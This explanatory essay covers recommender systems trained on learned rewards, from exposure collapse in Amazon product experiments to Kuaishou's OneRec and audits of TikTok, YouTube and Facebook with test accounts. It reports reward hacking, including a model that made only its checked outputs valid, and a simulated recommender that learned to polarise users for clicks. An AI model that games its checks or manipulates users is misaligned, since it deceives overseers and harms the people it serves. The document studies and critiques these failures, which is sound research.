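A recommender that chooses among existing products or videos can also learn from a reward. Developers usually train it first to predict users' past choices. Then it proposes several items for each user, a separate model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring proposals more likely. Repeated many times, this process in effect searches the catalogue for items that the scoring model overrates.

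Training a recommender against a learned reward can turn up harmful, high-scoring content without an attacker. Suppose the scoring model gives one lipstick a high score for nearly everyone. The recommender suggests it to a few users by chance, receives a high reward each time and starts suggesting it more often. If the scoring model is never updated, it keeps scoring the lipstick highly even though those users didn't want it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives this mismatch between a changing generator and a fixed reward model as one cause of failures in image and video generation. It also says that maximising reward alone pushes a generator towards a single output.

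### Fewer products in first place

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing in recommenders trained on Amazon review data for beauty and sports products. The beauty data have 15,750 test users and 7,819 products, and the sports data have 19,679 users and 10,052 products. The researchers held back each user's last product, and the recommender had to predict it from up to 20 earlier ones.

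The reward came from SASRec, a collaborative-filtering model that was trained once and then frozen. SASRec predicts a person's next choice from patterns in many people's histories. The recommender was a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that names each product by a code. It first learned to predict the next product. Then, over 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it proposed 16 products for each history, and training favoured those that SASRec scored above the average for the 16.

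On the beauty data, the number of different products that the recommender ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. Accuracy, measured by the share of users whose held-back product appeared in the top ten (the hit rate), went from 8.51% to 8.43%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sports data, the number of first-ranked products fell from 840 to 169, and the hit rate fell significantly, from 4.73% to 4.18%. Li and colleagues call a drop of at least 30% in the number of first-ranked products "exposure collapse".

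Hit rates also fell for people with less common tastes, which the average does not show. Among sports users whose held-back product was moderately popular, the hit rate fell from 1.23% to 0.54%.

The table compares rewards in the main version of the experiment, where each product's code is built from its description. The last three rewards are altered forms of SASRec's score.

| Reward used in training | Beauty: products ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: products ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
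|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Match with the user's actual next product | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| SASRec's score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Each product's average score only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Score minus the product's average | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| The same, divided by the product's spread | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

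The random and matching rewards are controls. Neither caused a collapse, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it. When SASRec itself ranked the whole beauty catalogue for different users, it put 3,407 different products first, but much of that variety disappeared when the recommender learned from its scores.

### The part of the score that ignores the user

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts. Let r(u, i) be SASRec's score of product i for user u, and let m(i) be the average of that score over all users. Define the user's deviation as e(u, i) = r(u, i) − m(i). Then

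r(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i)

and e averages zero across users for every product. All the personal information about a product is in e, while m is the same for everyone. A recommender can therefore raise its reward for all users at once by proposing products with a high m, without learning anything about their tastes.

Suppose SASRec's average score is 5 for product A and 3 for product B, and this user's score is 0.5 below average for A and 1 above average for B. Training on the raw scores, 4.5 for A and 4 for B, favours A, even though A scores lower for this user than for most people. Subtracting each product's average leaves −0.5 for A and +1 for B, so training favours B. Li and colleagues call this per-item centring. They estimated the averages from 4,000 histories before reinforcement learning began.

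Training on m alone left 32 beauty products in first place, while training on e alone left 1,830. Doubling the weight on m left 358 products and halving it left 1,349, and the numbers moved in the same direction in every setting tested. This is strong evidence that m contributes to the collapse, though it doesn't show how much. Correcting only the 1% of products with the highest averages achieved 27–44% of the improvement from full centring.

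Two other remedies did little. According to the survey of reward hacking, rescaling rewards within each group of proposals can magnify trivial differences. When Li and colleagues trained without that rescaling, the recommender still put only 637 beauty products and 239 sports products first. They also made the penalty for diverging from the starting model ten times stronger, which raised the beauty figure only from 837 to 847.

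Centring lowered the hit rate on the beauty data from 8.43% to 8.13%, a small but statistically significant loss in all three runs. This fits the worked example, where A is the likelier choice if the raw scores are good forecasts. Dividing by the spread of each product's scores as well keeps products with highly variable scores from getting the largest rewards. This gave similar accuracy on the beauty data and raised the sports hit rate to 4.64%, still below the starting model's 4.73%. When each product had its own arbitrary code instead of one based on its description, both corrections increased accuracy compared with the raw score.

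The harm in this study is that the system recommends too narrow a range of products, so sellers of unusual products lose customers and people with unusual tastes get worse suggestions. The researchers measured which products appeared but did not measure whether any were unsafe or misleading.

Concentration could still make a dangerous mistake more serious. On the sports data, each product that ranked first for at least one user did so for an average of 23 users before reward training and 116 afterwards. If one of those products were a faulty bicycle helmet, about five times as many people would see it first. Centring would not reliably protect them, and it could make some harmful products more likely to be recommended. For example, a slimming pill may have a low average score but score well above that average for someone with an eating disorder, and centring gives that deviation more influence.

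### What Kuaishou found in its own reward

Kuaishou, the short-video company, has trained a recommender against a learned reward on a live service. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. For 1% of its training samples, OneRec generated 128 candidate lists of videos, and a reward model predicted how long the user would watch and whether the user would follow or like. Training then favoured the highest-scoring list over the lowest-scoring one.

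Deng and colleagues used the same reward model to score the trained recommender. The highest estimated like rate among the recommendations rose from 6.6% to 12.0%. In a live test, OneRec increased total watch time by 1.68% over Kuaishou's older system, compared with 1.21% without the preference training. But they acknowledge that the live results were weak for likes and similar interactions. The near-doubling of the estimated like rate was therefore poor evidence of what users would do.

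The later version in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) replaces hand-tuned sums of predicted actions with a network that outputs one preference score, p. If y_k is 1 when the user takes action k and 0 otherwise, training minimises

−Σ w_k [y_k log p + (1 − y_k) log(1 − p)]

where w_k is the weight on action k. The report presents this as more personal than a weighted sum. But if the weights are the same for everyone, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

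p = Σ w_k p_k / Σ w_k

where p_k is the user's true probability of taking action k. This is the weighted sum from the first section, divided by a constant. With the weights used there, the helpful clip would score 0.80/13, or about 0.06, and the insulting clip 1.14/13, or about 0.09, so the insulting clip would still rank first. A real network only approximates this solution.

Kuaishou reports reward hacking in a simpler test, in which the only reward was the predicted chance that a user would view a video. In one version, a fixed earlier model proposed the videos for scoring. In the other, the current model did, so it could build on its own discoveries. Using the current model raised the predicted view rate by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app grew only from 1.51% to 1.56%. Kuaishou attributes this "slight reward hacking" to a poor definition of the reward.

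Part of the improvement was real, because the gain in watch time rose from 5.35% to 6.19%. Views and time in the app also need not rise together. In both versions, people watched about 14% fewer videos than under the old system, which is unexpected for a reward based on views.

In a clearer case, more than half of the codes that OneRec generated to name videos matched no video after reinforcement learning. The engineers added a reward for valid codes, and at first checked only the five most likely of 128 outputs. Those five soon became fully valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid codes only among the outputs being checked. When the engineers checked five outputs at random instead, overall validity climbed to 95%.

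Kuaishou also did not want to promote videos from content farms, which repost and cut up other videos, with uneven quality. Without a filter after ranking, OneRec showed a significantly larger share of these videos than the old system, although the report doesn't give the size of the difference. To reduce that share, the engineers multiplied the score of such videos by a factor below 1 whenever their share exceeded a chosen limit. This cut the videos' exposure by 9.59% while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

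Ordinary training and monitoring turned up content that scored too well, although nobody had set out to find it. The remedy depended on Kuaishou already being able to recognise content-farm videos, so it would not work for unlabelled videos promoting a false cure. The report also does not measure harm to viewers. It gives only the company's view that too many content-farm videos may damage the platform.

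### Rewarding what users do

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a partial move away from predicted rewards. It says that a recommender can exploit biases in a reward model without improving anything for users, and that rewards based on real feedback can avoid this. The new reward starts from how long a user watched a video.

The system compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length, because simply counting seconds would favor long videos. If someone watches a video for 40 seconds and had watched eight of ten videos of similar length for 40 seconds or less, the score is 0.8. Videos that score in roughly the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, those the user marks as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0.

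Kuaishou compared this rule with the reward model in live tests. The table shows changes relative to the earlier OneRec on the main app.

| | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% | +7.01% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% | +8.76% |
| Shares | +12.02% | +0.80% | +5.27% |

All three versions also used a new model design, so the gains don't come from the rewards alone. The differences in time spent are too small to favour either reward, since the smallest significant change is about 0.1% according to Kuaishou's earlier report. Results also vary between tests of the same setup, with comments rising by 0.94% in this test of direct feedback and by 6.39% in a separate one.

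The difference in likes, comments and shares is more informative. The reward model combines several actions, while the feedback rule mostly measures watch time, and each version improved more on what its reward counted. The two versions therefore differed in what the reward measured as well as in whether it used predicted or real behaviour. To isolate the benefit of real behaviour, Kuaishou would have to compare predicted and actual watch time under the same rule.

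Direct feedback removes most of the modelling error (the gap between predicted and actual engagement), but not the gap between engagement and value to the user. An alarming video about a false cure earns +1 if viewers watch it to the end, and people who believe it will rarely give it a dislike, which would earn −1.

Direct feedback also doesn't guarantee broad exposure. When Kuaishou sent all requests in a test group to OneRec-V2, views of new videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on a lighter version, compared with the earlier OneRec. Likes, comments and shares each rose by more than 10%. The test compared whole systems, so the new reward may not have caused the fall. But a platform that looked only at engagement would have missed it.

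### When the recommender changes the user

So far, the reward has depended on which items the recommender finds. A system trained on long-term engagement can also increase its reward by changing what the user will click later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls this user tampering. Under the paper's definition, it occurs when a trained recommender makes at least one choice it would not have made if the same training had taken place in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

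They built a simulation to see whether training would produce it. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for every click. Its input doesn't include the probabilities, only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked.

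The simulated users can also become more polarised. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps that chance at 0.75. The same rule applies to right-wing users who see left-wing articles, with the sides swapped. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

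Tampering can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking an article from their own side by exactly 1.1. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing articles yields 12 expected clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first yields 0.7 clicks, but raises the chance for left-wing articles to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles then yield about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

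Showing the first opposing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1, but adds 0.04 to the expected clicks from each left-wing article that follows, so eight of those articles make up the loss. A recommender that optimized only for the next click would never show the opposing article.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each possible action in each situation. They chose a basic form that provably converges on the best policy, so that poor training could not explain a failure to tamper. They trained the recommender on five users, from strong left to strong right, and then ran 10,000 test sessions with each.

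For the left-wing and right-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of a session, it inferred which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, despite their low click rates. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side and received the extra clicks. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not been trained on, but not on the centrist user, whose preferences it could not change.

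A simpler policy earned a similar reward by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to the one with the best results. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign of danger, because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though a less manipulative one was almost as good. But the simpler policy also polarises the user by accident, since about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. Training a second recommender on users whose preferences cannot change would show how much of the learned strategy depends on tampering, and would match the definition more closely.

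The researchers acknowledge that they built the polarising effect into the simulation in a highly simplified form, and they list longer sessions, more varied content, more realistic users and larger learning systems as further work. The simulation also represents polarisation as a higher chance of clicking on content from one's own side. Reward and harm therefore rise together by design, so the simulation cannot show how often they would do so among real people. It does show that rewarding a recommender for clicks is enough to make it polarise users, if polarised users click more and the system can learn the connection.

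Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on an early version of the study by deliberately designing rewards that encourage a simulated recommender to shift political beliefs. Sparr does not claim that platforms do this, or that current methods would make it possible.

Recommenders can also change users without planning ahead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a recommender that learns from its users and treats their preferences as fixed, even though its suggestions shift them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) adds harm to a model of this kind. Its users can become more likely to consume harmful content, and the paper looks for policies that balance clicks against that harm. In a film-recommendation test that combined real data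 with simulated behaviour, these policies did better than the alternatives on both clicks and harm.

Evidence from real users is harder to get. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses public ratings of Amazon books to study whether Amazon's recommender made it harder over time for people to change their preferences. Its measure, barrier-to-exit, is the effort a user must make to show that their tastes in a category have changed. The ratings are a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses, and the researchers could not see the system's scores. A rise in barrier-to-exit might therefore have causes other than a recommender that had learned to keep people's preferences from changing.

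One proposed safeguard against tampering is to model a user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts, whatever the user later does. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a model soon goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

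The safeguard also brings back the modelling error that Kuaishou tried to remove, because it replaces real feedback with predictions. OneRec-V2 is rewarded for how long people watch each video, so its training does little to encourage sacrificing engagement now for more later. But its developers want the next version to optimise long-term value directly. If they measure that value by engagement, the system could be rewarded for showing videos that change viewers' tastes in ways that make them watch more.

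## Test accounts run by people on live platforms

Kasirzadeh and Evans had to invent both a recommender and its users. A researcher with a test account on a live platform only has to invent the user's age, sex and location, and decide in advance what the account will watch, like, follow and search for. Someone then uses the account according to those rules and sorts the recommendations by how harmful they are.

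The tester never sees R in these studies. People judge H, usually guided by the platform's rules. The search is deliberate but simple, because the researchers pick one pattern of behaviour they suspect leads to harmful recommendations and follow it, while automated accounts can try many more patterns.

### Carol and Karen

In the summer of 2019, a Facebook researcher created a test account for Carol Smith, a fictional conservative mother from Wilmington, North Carolina, with an interest in politics, parenting and Christianity. The study's full title described it as a test of "Misinfo & Polarization Risks Encountered through Recommendation Systems", according to VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*. The account first followed a few well-known pages, including those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump.

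Facebook was recommending polarising pages to Carol within a day. Within two days, it was suggesting groups devoted to QAnon, a baseless conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers, although she had shown no interest in conspiracy theories. The researcher described the result as "a barrage of extreme, conspiratorial, and graphic content". The timeline comes from an NBC News account included in *Incident I00114*, part of the DISARM Foundation's public catalogue of disinformation incidents.

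CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* adds that the researcher engaged with what Facebook suggested. The account therefore tested where Facebook would lead a cooperative user, starting from pages that millions of people follow. But one account can't show how often conservative mothers get harmful recommendations, and the press reports don't give the number this account received.

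The same research included a liberal test account, Karen Jones, with the same age and home state as Carol. USA Today reported in 2021 that Karen liked Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and that Facebook recommended anti-Trump pages to her, including one that had put an orangutan's face on Trump's. Both accounts drifted towards more partisan material. Since they followed different pages from the start, comparing them can't show whether Facebook treated one side worse.

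Facebook told NBC that Carol was a single hypothetical user, but that the study had helped inform its decision to remove QAnon from the platform. In 2021 a company representative told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that Facebook had stopped recommending new, civic or political groups around the time of the Capitol attack and had not resumed. That would have closed Carol's route to QAnon groups, at least for groups that Facebook recognised as political.

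### A username about weight

Outside groups use the same method without access to internal data. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, opened eight TikTok accounts for invented 13-year-olds, two each in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In each country, one account had an ordinary female username and the other had a username containing "loseweight".

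The researchers scrolled through each account's main feed for 30 minutes. When a video was about body image, mental health, eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, they watched it for ten seconds and liked it. They immediately skipped all other videos and did not search for anything. The table shows how many videos of each kind the two groups of accounts received.

| Subject of video | Four ordinary usernames | Four "loseweight" usernames |
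|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 |
| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |

The Center concluded that TikTok targets vulnerable teenagers, because accounts whose names mentioned losing weight received three times as many videos about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide as the other accounts (109 compared with 35). Nearly all of the extra videos were about self-harm and suicide. The accounts with weight-loss names received barely more videos about eating disorders and only a fifth as many about body image, which would be strange if TikTok had treated the username as a sign of worry about weight.

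The likes could also explain the difference. An account that happens to receive a few sad videos early on likes them all, receives more and likes those too. On the "loseweight" accounts, mental health videos rose from 6% of the feed in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten. Accounts that start out identical can end up with very different feeds, and four accounts in each group are too few to separate the effect of a username from luck. Twenty pairs would give a much better estimate of that effect.

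The harm measure is also broad. The researchers counted recovery videos together with those that encouraged self-harm, arguing that a video's intent is often unclear and that even a well-meant one can distress people. One showed someone flushing razor blades down a toilet to stop self-harming. Others were plainly dangerous for a 13-year-old to see, including six that discussed a wish or plan to attempt suicide.

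The best-known figure, a video about mental health or body image every 39 seconds, depends on scrolling speed. Someone who skips most videos sees many more per minute than someone who watches them to the end. The share of recommended videos that are about these topics would be easier to compare with ordinary use.

### What YouTube suggests next

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) tested recommendations without using likes or follows. Its researchers registered an account for a 13-year-old girl and searched for 20 terms related to eating disorders, such as "ED inspo". From the top ten results for each term, they selected 100 videos and playlists that they judged harmful. They opened each one and recorded the first ten suggestions in the "Up Next" panel beside it. They deleted the account's viewing history and cookies so that each of the 100 trials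 represented a new user watching a first video about eating disorders.

At least two researchers agreed on each classification, using YouTube's rules as the standard. They judged 344 of the 1,000 recommendations to be harmful eating disorder content. Adding other videos about eating disorders or weight loss brought the total to 638. Fifty recommendations involved self-harm or suicide.

The researchers used a virtual private network to place the account in the United States, so the baseline is the American figure for 2024, one in three. Some news reports give one in four, which doesn't match this count. The ten suggestions beside a single video tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. If the correlation among the ten were 0.3, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

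When the researchers reported 100 of the harmful videos, YouTube removed 17, restricted one to adults and added a crisis panel to another. The other 81 were unchanged two weeks later. YouTube may have failed to enforce its rules, or its moderators may read them more narrowly than the Center does. Independent raters who didn't know where the videos came from could help settle this.

The test reveals little about one of YouTube's safeguards. The company said that since 2023 it had limited how often it repeatedly recommended videos idealising certain body weights to American teenagers, reasoning that one such video may be harmless but many may not be. Because the test cleared the account's history after every video, the limit had almost no earlier recommendations to count.

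The Center has since tested YouTube again. Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026) describes the result as a partial improvement. The cause is hard to identify. If testers search again for starting videos, and YouTube has removed the worst ones from its search results, the new starting videos will be milder and would lead to milder suggestions even if YouTube had not changed its ranking. Reopening the videos from 2024 that are still online would separate the effect of the search removals from that of any change in ranking.

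### The second hour on TikTok

In late 2026 the Center, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *The Looks Trap*, a test of what TikTok shows boys. The report concerns looksmaxxing, an online subculture in which young men try to perfect their appearance. The advice ranges from exercise and skin care to steroids, injected peptides and "bonesmashing", hitting one's facial bones to reshape them.

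Clubic's *TikTok recommande des vidéos de looksmaxxing qui vantent des méthodes extrêmes* describes the six accounts, all registered as 13-year-old boys, with two each in the United States, Britain and Ireland. For an hour, the researchers scrolled through the feed and liked videos about physique, looksmaxxing or self-harm. They then made ten searches about looksmaxxing, some with deliberate misspellings, and followed accounts devoted to it. In a second hour of scrolling, they liked only dangerous content.

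One TikTok test account received a video about suicide or self-harm within five minutes, and harmful looksmaxxing content appeared within eight. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules in the researchers' judgement, according to the Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports a total of 6,781 posts and one violation every 29 seconds in the second hour. These figures imply about 745 violations among roughly 3,000 posts in that hour, or about seven seconds per post.

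Recommendations about suicide and self-harm were 19 times as common in the second hour as in the first. This is the most alarming result but the least certain. Towards the end, three of the six accounts entered what the researchers called a rabbit hole of such content, and those three probably account for most of the increase. One account never received any. A large multiple can also come from a small starting number, as in the 2022 test, where six videos became 74.

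TikTok may not have connected an interest in appearance with suicide by itself. The researchers searched for looksmaxxing, but they also followed a rule to like self-harm videos whenever they appeared, and those likes may have brought more. Between the two hours, they also changed the searches, the follows and the kind of video they liked. Two further sets of accounts would help separate these effects. One would scroll for two hours without searching or following anyone, and the other would like videos about appearance but skip those about self-harm.

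### Instagram's protections for teenagers

Instagram's Teen Accounts have stricter default settings for users under 18. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, published tests of them with academic researchers and child-safety groups. They acted out situations that each safety feature was supposed to prevent, such as an adult trying to message a teenager who doesn't follow them. They judged 30 of the 47 features to be missing or ineffective, nine to work with limitations, and eight to work fully. Meta replied that the testers had misrepresented its tools and how families use them, and that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content.

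Both could be right. If a company promises that a setting blocks something, a single failure disproves the promise, however unusual the test account. But a setting that sometimes fails may reduce the amount of harmful material teenagers see. The count of 30 can't settle this, because it gives a minor feature the same weight as one that protects millions of children.

Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Teen Experiences on Social Media* scored the sexual suggestiveness of videos shown to test accounts for invented teenagers and adults on TikTok and on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. Over the first 40 minutes, Reels recommendations averaged 1.35 for the teenager and 1.5 for the adult. If the two accounts were otherwise alike, being registered as a teenager lowered the score by only 10%. Including an adult account makes it possible to measure what the protection for teenagers changes, which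 the Center's test accounts for 13-year-olds do not.

### Would a real teenager do this?

TikTok's answer to these tests has hardly changed. The Independent's *TikTok ‘pushing harmful content into teenagers’ feeds’, study says* reports that in 2022 a spokesperson said the accounts' activity did not reflect how real people behave or what they see. In 2026 the company said that a later experiment did not reflect ordinary teenage use and that such content is neither unique to TikTok nor popular there, according to UA.News' *TikTok polecał filmy o samookaleczeniu testowym kontom nastolatków*.

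The objection is right about prevalence, the share of all recommendations that are harmful. If b stands for a pattern of behaviour,

prevalence = Σ (share of viewing that follows b) × (harm rate under b)

where the sum runs over all patterns. A test account estimates the harm rate for one b and provides no information about how common that b is. Suppose that the harm rate is 25% for teenagers who behave like the accounts in *The Looks Trap* and 0.1% for everyone else. If the first group does 1 in 200 of all teenage viewing, prevalence is about 0.2%. If it does 1 in 20, prevalence is about 1.3%. The test result is the same in both cases.

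Running more accounts with the same rules would make the 25% estimate more precise, but the number of real teenagers who behave this way would still be unknown. The Center overreaches when it generalizes from its own accounts to "teens", as in its headline about a video every 39 seconds.

The objection does not refute the narrower claim that a path exists from a new account to harmful recommendations, because one account is enough to prove it. Some real children come close to taking that path, though TikTok could reply that nobody would. The Center for Countering Digital Hate cites the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who had liked, shared or saved 2,100 Instagram posts about suicide, self-harm or depression in the six months before she died, or about 12 a day. Such a test should represent a user like her, even if she is far from average.

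An internal Meta study of real teenagers, described in Politis' *The Internet's Latest Beauty Fixation*, found that those who often felt bad about their bodies saw substantially more eating-disorder-adjacent content than their peers did. This fits the pattern in the test accounts, although unhappy teenagers may seek out such content, and it may also make them unhappy.

A path is more worrying when a user has to do little to follow it. Liking every dangerous video for an hour takes persistence, but a test for the British radio station LBC required much less. Hand's *Self-harm, eating disorders, golly dolls and Bernard Manning* describes an invented 13-year-old girl who searched TikTok once, for "skinny". Within minutes her feed was full of videos glorifying anorexia, including advice on eating fewer than 500 calories a day. LBC also posed as a boy and watched only what TikTok suggested, which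 included graphic explanations of sex acts. Carol's path was also easy to follow, since it began with Fox News.

Amnesty International tested a path of intermediate difficulty. Its French teenage accounts engaged with mental health videos and reached ones that romanticised suicide within three to four hours. Revealing Reality, a research company that records what real children see on their phones, describes a 14-year-old who scrolls through TikTok for about that long, three and a half hours, on an average day. The two-hour tests may therefore be milder than ordinary use in this respect.

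A tester could answer much of the objection by running several accounts, each behaving less extremely than the last. One could like every harmful video, another half of them, and a third only one in ten while also watching plenty of football. If the third account still reached dangerous content, TikTok would find it much harder to dismiss the path as artificial. The tests would also need to last longer than two hours. Computer scientists at Northwestern University found that engagement signals change TikTok's feed only temporarily, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). A feed that is harmful in the second hour may therefore no longer be harmful a week later.

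Recordings of real feeds avoid the problem of invented behaviour, but families must volunteer, and children may scroll differently when they know someone will watch the recording. Researchers also can't ethically steer a real child towards suicide videos to find out how extreme the recommendations become, so test accounts remain useful for studying the worst cases.

### Which part of the score is responsible

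Even a perfectly realistic test account can't show why a platform recommended a video. Suppose a feed could show either of two videos next, and its ranking model makes these predictions.

| | Full watch | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation diet | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Cooking lesson | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The diet video ranks first whatever positive weights the platform gives to watching and commenting, and it would still rank first if the platform ignored comments. A tester who sees only the ranking can't tell which weight is responsible, and changing either one alone might not help.

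The Center's 344 harmful suggestions may have come mostly or entirely from matching topics, rather than from a learned forecast of engagement. A recommender that listed only the videos most similar to the one on screen would also suggest eating disorder videos to someone watching one. Opening 100 harmless videos about food would give a baseline, but it would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict fewer harmful suggestions there.

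What a test account is shown also depends on which videos the platform has available to recommend. Instagram Reels recommended far more sexually suggestive videos than TikTok across all of Cybersecurity for Democracy's invented users. The author could not tell whether Instagram's algorithm favoured such videos or whether TikTok's stricter enforcement had left fewer to recommend.

Testers can learn which user signals change a feed by varying one at a time, for example by comparing an account that only lingers on diet videos with one that only likes them. But this doesn't reveal the weights in the platform's ranking score. A like may bring more diet videos because it raises their predicted watch time, even if likes have no weight in the score. To find out what a weight does, testers need an experiment that changes only that weight.

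## Test accounts run by software

A person who runs a test account usually decides in advance what the account will like. Software can also choose each action in response to what the feed has just shown, and learn which actions bring up more of the target content. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for harmful recommendations as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a simulated user learns to steer the recommender. This reverses the roles in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where a recommender learned to steer a user.

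### How AutoLike learns

The tester picks a topic, such as eating disorders, and a sentiment, positive or negative. A classifier gives every recommended video two scores from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The first is its confidence that the video is about the topic, and the second is its confidence that the tone is negative. This pair of scores is the state. The tester also sets a goal, such as (1, 1), which means a video clearly on the topic and clearly negative.

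The software can skip the current video, watch it, like it, bookmark it or repost it. TikTok then shows the next video, and the state of that video determines the reward:

reward = 1 − (distance from the new state to the goal) / √2

The longest possible distance is √2, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. If the new state is (0.6, 0.7) and the goal is (1, 1), the distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The reward is 1 − 0.5/√2, or about 0.65.

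The software learns by Q-learning, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did. After each step, it updates Q(s, a), the estimated long-term reward of action a in state s:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [reward + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The constant α sets how far one observation moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the current value of liking a video is 2, the best value in the new state is 3, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. With a reward of 0.65, the bracket comes to 0.65 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.35, so the value of liking rises to 2.135. The software usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random in case it works better.

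The state describes only the video on screen, although TikTok's next choice depends on the account's whole history. A like may therefore have a different effect on the tenth video than on the thousandth, but the software cannot represent the difference. The reward also favours videos that the classifier is unsure about. A cheerful video that is clearly on the topic, (1, 0), scores 0.29, while a video that the classifier cannot categorise, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5. A search could therefore score fairly well by collecting videos that confuse the classifier.

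### What Le and colleagues ran on TikTok

The full method needs thousands of videos for each topic. At 30 seconds per video, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts because it suspected a bot or excessive use. Le and colleagues therefore left out the learning and used a fixed rule. The software liked a video if the classifier's confidence was above 0.5 and skipped it otherwise. When the target combined a topic with sadness, they raised the threshold to 0.6.

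Each run lasted at least 100 videos and continued until the software had liked four of the last ten videos. The software then scrolled through 50 more without liking anything, to see whether the feed would keep supplying the same content. There were eight experiments of about 150 videos each, including a control that only scrolled. In the other seven, the software looked for pets, sports, sadness on any topic, and sad videos about pets, cats, the weather and mental health.

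After about 100 videos, the pets run had received three times as many matching videos as the control, and the sports run twice as many. Sad mental-health content, including videos about depression, bereavement, body image and self-harm, reached twice the control level after 125 videos and three times the control level by the end. Aiming for sadness alone made no discernible difference. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok personalises by topic more than by sentiment.

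The run for sadness alone still met the target of four likes in ten, after about 25 extra videos, so meeting the target is not evidence that the software steered the feed. If a fifth of ordinary videos count as sad, a random ten will include at least four sad ones about 12% of the time. The last 50 videos are better evidence because the stopping rule did not select them. If the control received matching videos at a steady rate, a rise from twice to three times the control's total means that videos among these 50 matched more than five times as often as the control's.

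Le and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Results may also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier studies, and the overall findings changed significantly.

Running several accounts for the same invented person can show how much feeds vary by chance. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X after the 2024 American election, 80 for each of 14 invented people. A language model played each person and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than the chronological feed of followed accounts. That comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking, because the ranked feed also includes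 posts from accounts the user does not follow.

Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping the behaviour instructions the same. Averaged over all 14 people, the changes had little effect. Effects on individual people were about twice as common as chance would produce, so roughly half may be false alarms.

### Searching with a fallible classifier

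AutoLike's classifier uses a video's description and audio transcript, but not its images. Le and colleagues checked it by hand on 126 videos, half of them about mental health. It recognised 87% of the mental-health videos and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. It did worse on some eating-disorder and self-harm videos, which are among the most important to recognise.

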